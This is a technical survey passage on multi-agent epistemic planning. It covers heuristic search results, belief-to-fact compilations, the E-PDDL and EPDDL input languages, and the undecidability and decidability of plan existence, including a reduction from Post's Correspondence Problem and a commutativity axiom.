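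Across all six benchmarks, the network solved 59 of the 66 test problems within ten minutes, and breadth-first search solved 61. On the problems that both solved, the network typically expanded 64 models, compared with 242 for breadth-first search, but took slightly longer. It did worst on Grapevine, in which agents share secrets with whoever is in the same room. It solved eight of those twelve problems, and breadth-first search solved ten. With five agents, neither search found a plan of five or six steps.

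A network trained on two other benchmarks also transferred to the coin problem. With it, the search expanded 1,793 models to find the seven-step plan, almost as few as with the network trained on the coin. This more general network solved 64 of 75 problems, while the four hand-designed heuristics from H-EFP each solved between 37 and 62.

The predicted distance is not reliable enough to guide the search alone. When deep used only that distance, without counting the steps already taken, it solved 49 of 79 problems instead of 75. With one way of encoding the worlds, it failed on the coin problems that need six and seven steps, and on another problem it returned a plan of 1,951 steps when six were enough.

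### Turning beliefs into ordinary facts

Planners for problems without beliefs are highly developed, so several researchers translate beliefs into facts that these planners can handle. Each translation restricts what the agents can believe.

*Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (Muise et al., 2015) turns each belief formula, such as Bel_B ¬Bel_A tail, into a single fact, and limits how deeply beliefs can be nested to keep the number of facts finite. With eight fluents and three agents, there are at most 688 such formulas with up to two belief operators, and 4,144 with up to three.

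These formulas cannot contain "or", which is awkward for sensing, because we cannot split what B learns from watching A peek, Bel_B (Bel_A tail ∨ Bel_A ¬tail), into separate beliefs. The modeller can get around this with an extra fluent such as "A has seen the coin". The goal for C is easier to express, since Bel_C ¬Kw_A tail is equivalent to

Bel_C ¬Bel_A tail ∧ Bel_C ¬Bel_A ¬tail.

Fabiano, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *E-PDDL*, object that the modeller has to write out how each action changes everyone's beliefs, whereas EFP derives these changes from who is watching. When A peeks at the coin, for example, one effect is that A knows that the onlookers know that A knows how the coin lies, while the onlookers do not know it themselves. Such an effect is easy to forget or get wrong. But writing out the effects gives the modeller more freedom, for example to define an action in which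 someone opens the box and comes to believe that the coin is tails up.

**Recording which states an agent can tell apart.** *Beliefs in Multiagent Planning* (Kominis and Geffner, 2015) tracks what would happen from each possible starting state. For every agent and every pair of starting states, a fact records whether the agent can tell the two apart. After A peeks, A can tell the state where the coin started heads up from the one where it started tails up, but B and C still cannot.

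In this method, every agent notices every action, so B and C automatically know that A has learned which side of the coin is up. The method therefore cannot represent a plan that keeps C oblivious to A's action.

**Recording who sees what.** *A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, 2016) uses facts like "A sees whether the coin lies tails up" and "B sees whether A sees whether the coin lies tails up". An agent knows a fact if it is true and the agent sees whether it is true. If A peeks at the coin while B watches A, both example facts become true.

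C does not see whether A sees the coin, so C doesn't know that A knows which side is up. But A wants C to believe, falsely, that A does *not* know. The system represents only knowledge, so its plans can leave C ignorant but cannot give C a false belief. Engesser and colleagues extend this approach to false beliefs with entries for true and mere belief.

*Planning with Multi-Agent Belief Using Justified Perspectives* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2023) describes a planner that works out beliefs from the sequence of physical states so far, instead of storing them. A function determines what each agent can see in each state. An agent believes that something still has the value it had when the agent last saw it, unless the agent has seen evidence to the contrary. To work out what agent B believes about agent A's beliefs, the planner reconstructs the sequence as B saw it, then applies the same rule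 to A within that sequence.

If A sees heads and looks away while B turns the coin over, A still believes the coin shows heads. When A looks again, the new observation replaces the old one, so A avoids the contradictory beliefs that product update would produce. The method works less well if an agent has only partial information, for example if A believes that the coin lies tails up or the lamp is on, without having a belief about either one separately.

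| Approach | What determines who learns what | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| EFP, EFP 2.0, PLATO | The observer class of each agent | Every step needs an update of the whole model |
| Muise and colleagues | Effects on individual beliefs | No "or" inside beliefs, and a limit on nesting |
| Kominis and Geffner | Which starting states each agent can tell apart | No oblivious agents |
| Cooper and colleagues | Facts about who sees what | No false beliefs |
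| Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky | What each agent last saw | Little room for partial information |

The first row is the natural choice for A's original goal because the goal combines a partial observer's "or" with an oblivious agent's false belief. If nobody needs to be deceived, the method of Kominis and Geffner avoids updating Kripke models.

### Input languages

These planners also take input in different formats, which makes them hard to compare on the same problem. Classical planners share a standard language, PDDL, which separates the general description of actions from the details of a particular problem. Fabiano and colleagues' E-PDDL extends PDDL to beliefs, and their software translates E-PDDL into input for both EFP and the planner by Muise and colleagues.

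The running example for E-PDDL is the coin in the box. The formula [?i](has_key ?i) means that agent i believes that i has the key, and it can serve as the precondition for opening the box. The modeller also labels each action as world-altering, sensing or an announcement, as in mA*. Because actions have parameters, one description of peeking covers all three agents, whereas EFP's input language needs a separate description for each.

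E-PDDL keeps most of the restrictions of mA*. A precondition may be any belief formula, but a sensing action can reveal only one fluent, and the modeller cannot define new types of action. A later language with almost the same name, EPDDL (Burigana and Fabiano, 2022), lets modellers define their own event models, so it can describe actions outside the three types in mA*, provided the planner supports them.

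### Why no planner can solve every problem

The plan existence problem is to decide whether a given planning problem has a solution. In classical planning, an algorithm can always decide this, because finitely many fluents allow only finitely many states. With beliefs about beliefs, models can keep growing, so a search may run forever without finding a plan or showing that none exists.

The plan existence problem is undecidable for epistemic planning in general, so researchers have looked for restrictions that make it decidable. A common one limits the *modal depth* of preconditions, which is how deeply their belief operators are nested. "The box is open" has depth 0, "A believes that the coin lies tails up" has depth 1, and "B believes that A believes it" has depth 2.

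| Depth of preconditions | No action changes facts | Actions may change facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decidable | Decidable |
| At most 1 | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| At most 2 | Undecidable | Undecidable |

In the right-hand column, whether and how a fact changes may depend only on other facts, not on beliefs. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) showed that the entry for depth 1 without changes of fact is undecidable, which was previously unknown. A table in the 2023 paper on decidability by Burigana and colleagues lists the neighbouring entry, with changes of fact, as decidable, but the paper's introduction correctly calls it undecidable. Achilleos's result confirms this, since the problems that allow changes of fact include those whose actions change no facts.

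In the coin story, every precondition has depth 0 except the one for shouting, which requires the speaker to believe what they shout. The problem is therefore decidable if we remove shouting and use the ordinary product update, even though C can miss actions.

### A puzzle hidden in a planning problem

Achilleos's proof uses a puzzle known as Post's Correspondence Problem. We have some types of block, each with one string of 0s and 1s on the top and another on the bottom. The question is whether we can lay blocks side by side, using each type as often as we like, so that the top and bottom rows spell the same string. Take these two blocks:

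| | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 11 |
| Bottom | 01 | 1 |

Block 1 followed by block 2 gives 011 in both rows, so this puzzle has a solution. No algorithm can decide for every set of blocks whether a solution exists.

Achilleos turns each puzzle into a planning problem that has a plan exactly if the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that decides whether a plan exists would therefore also solve Post's problem, which no algorithm can do.

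The initial model has a root world with two branches, one for the top row and one for the bottom. Each branch ends in a supply of worlds labelled 0 and 1, which are linked to themselves and to each other. There are three kinds of action:

- *Add a block.* The event model contains a chain of events, one for each symbol on the block. Product update combines these events with worlds from the supply, which makes both branches longer by the right symbols. The supply remains at the ends for the next block.
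- *Finish adding.* This removes the supply, so that no more blocks can follow.
- *Remove a symbol.* There is one such action for 0 and one for 1. It deletes the last world of each branch if both have that symbol. Otherwise it marks the attempt as failed.

The goal is to add at least one block and then empty both branches without a failure. For our two blocks, a successful plan is to add block 1, add block 2, finish adding, and then remove 1, 1 and 0. If we add only block 1, the top row ends in 0 and the bottom row in 1, so removing either 0 or 1 leads to a failure.

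These actions change only what the agent considers possible, by creating, deleting and relinking worlds. A special world is linked to every world on the branches, and a failed removal cuts one of these links. No later action can undo this, because no action changes facts or creates links where there were none.

Preconditions of depth 1 are enough because whether an event applies at a world depends only on that world and those one link away. For example, the last world on a branch has a link to a world marked "end", so a precondition can identify it without referring to the rest of the branch. Earlier proofs relied on actions that change facts or on preconditions of depth 2.

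This version has one agent, whose beliefs satisfy only condition K. The problem becomes decidable if the agent also satisfies condition 5, and so always knows what she does not believe. With two agents, it is undecidable even if both satisfy S5. In the proof, Achilleos alternates between the two agents' links along each branch and puts a separator between the symbols, so that transitivity and symmetry do not create shortcuts.

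Adding a block requires a separate event for each symbol and a carefully arranged chain of links, while a sensing action in mA*, such as peeking, always has the same three events. The proof therefore does not show that planning with such sensing actions is undecidable.

### Restrictions that guarantee an answer

In their 2023 paper, Burigana and colleagues restrict the agents' knowledge instead of the preconditions. They add a *commutativity* axiom to S5. If K_i φ means that agent i knows φ, the axiom is

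K_i K_j φ → K_j K_i φ.

If A knows that B knows φ, then B must also know that A knows φ. In terms of links, if we can get from world u to world w by following one of B's links and then one of A's, we can also get there by following one of A's links and then one of B's.

This means that with n agents, every reachable world is at most n steps away. For example, the axiom lets us rearrange a chain of links that belong to agents A, B, A, C and B as A, A, B, B and C. In S5, we can replace two consecutive links of the same agent with one, which shortens the chain to A, B and C.

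Burigana and colleagues use this to show that two worlds are bisimilar if they agree on all formulas up to depth n + 1. With finitely many fluents and agents, only finitely many such formulas differ in meaning. Merging bisimilar worlds therefore puts a fixed limit on the size of a model, so there are only finitely many models to search. Breadth-first search either finds a plan or checks every model without finding one.

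The axiom also makes common knowledge among A, B and C simpler to check. Checking K_A K_B K_C φ is enough, because every longer chain reduces to it.

Burigana and colleagues apply their result to Kominis and Geffner's system and to the part of mA* in which every agent sees all world-altering actions and is a full or partial observer of all sensing actions and announcements. They leave out oblivious agents, so the result covers A's peek while B and C watch, but not A's plan to distract C.

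Commutativity also rules out some ordinary problems. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals can communicate only through a messenger who may be captured on the way. Each confirmation adds another level of knowledge, but the generals never reach common knowledge of the plan to attack, so an ordinary search never ends. With the axiom, the search stops at once and returns "no". This answer is correct, but the planner reaches it only because it must reject any action that produces a model violating the axiom, and the first message would do so.

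The starting model must also satisfy the axiom. It does not in the story of the three children who know that at least one of them is dirty. Suppose only A is dirty. B considers it possible that A and B are both dirty, and in that case A would consider it possible that only B is dirty. For the links to commute, the model would have to include a world where nobody is dirty, but the children have ruled this out.

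Weaker versions of the axiom allow more, but not all of them keep the problem decidable. One version requires the order to be reversible only for longer alternating chains, such as

K_i K_j K_i K_j φ → K_j K_i K_j K_i φ.

Plan existence is still decidable with two agents, but Burigana and colleagues prove that it is undecidable with three or more by encoding a simple type of computer as a planning problem.

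For mA*, there is a shorter proof that planning is decidable when no agent is oblivious, and it does not need commutativity. We saw earlier that the number of reachable worlds grows only when an agent misses an action, so in this case it never grows. The proof also covers the three dirty children, provided that the actions are of the kinds that mA* allows.

With oblivious agents, our earlier limit on the number of reachable worlds applies. The limit doubles with every agent who has missed something, so two starting worlds and three agents give at most 16 reachable worlds. Since only finitely many different models fit within this limit, a planner that deletes unreachable worlds and recognises repeated models will eventually finish its search, even if some preconditions involve beliefs.

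This argument applies to the standard mA* update without the repair for false beliefs, because the repair changes links in a way that the limit does not cover. The limit also does not hold for conditional links. Even a finite search can take far too long to complete, because two starting worlds and twenty agents already allow models with more than two million worlds.
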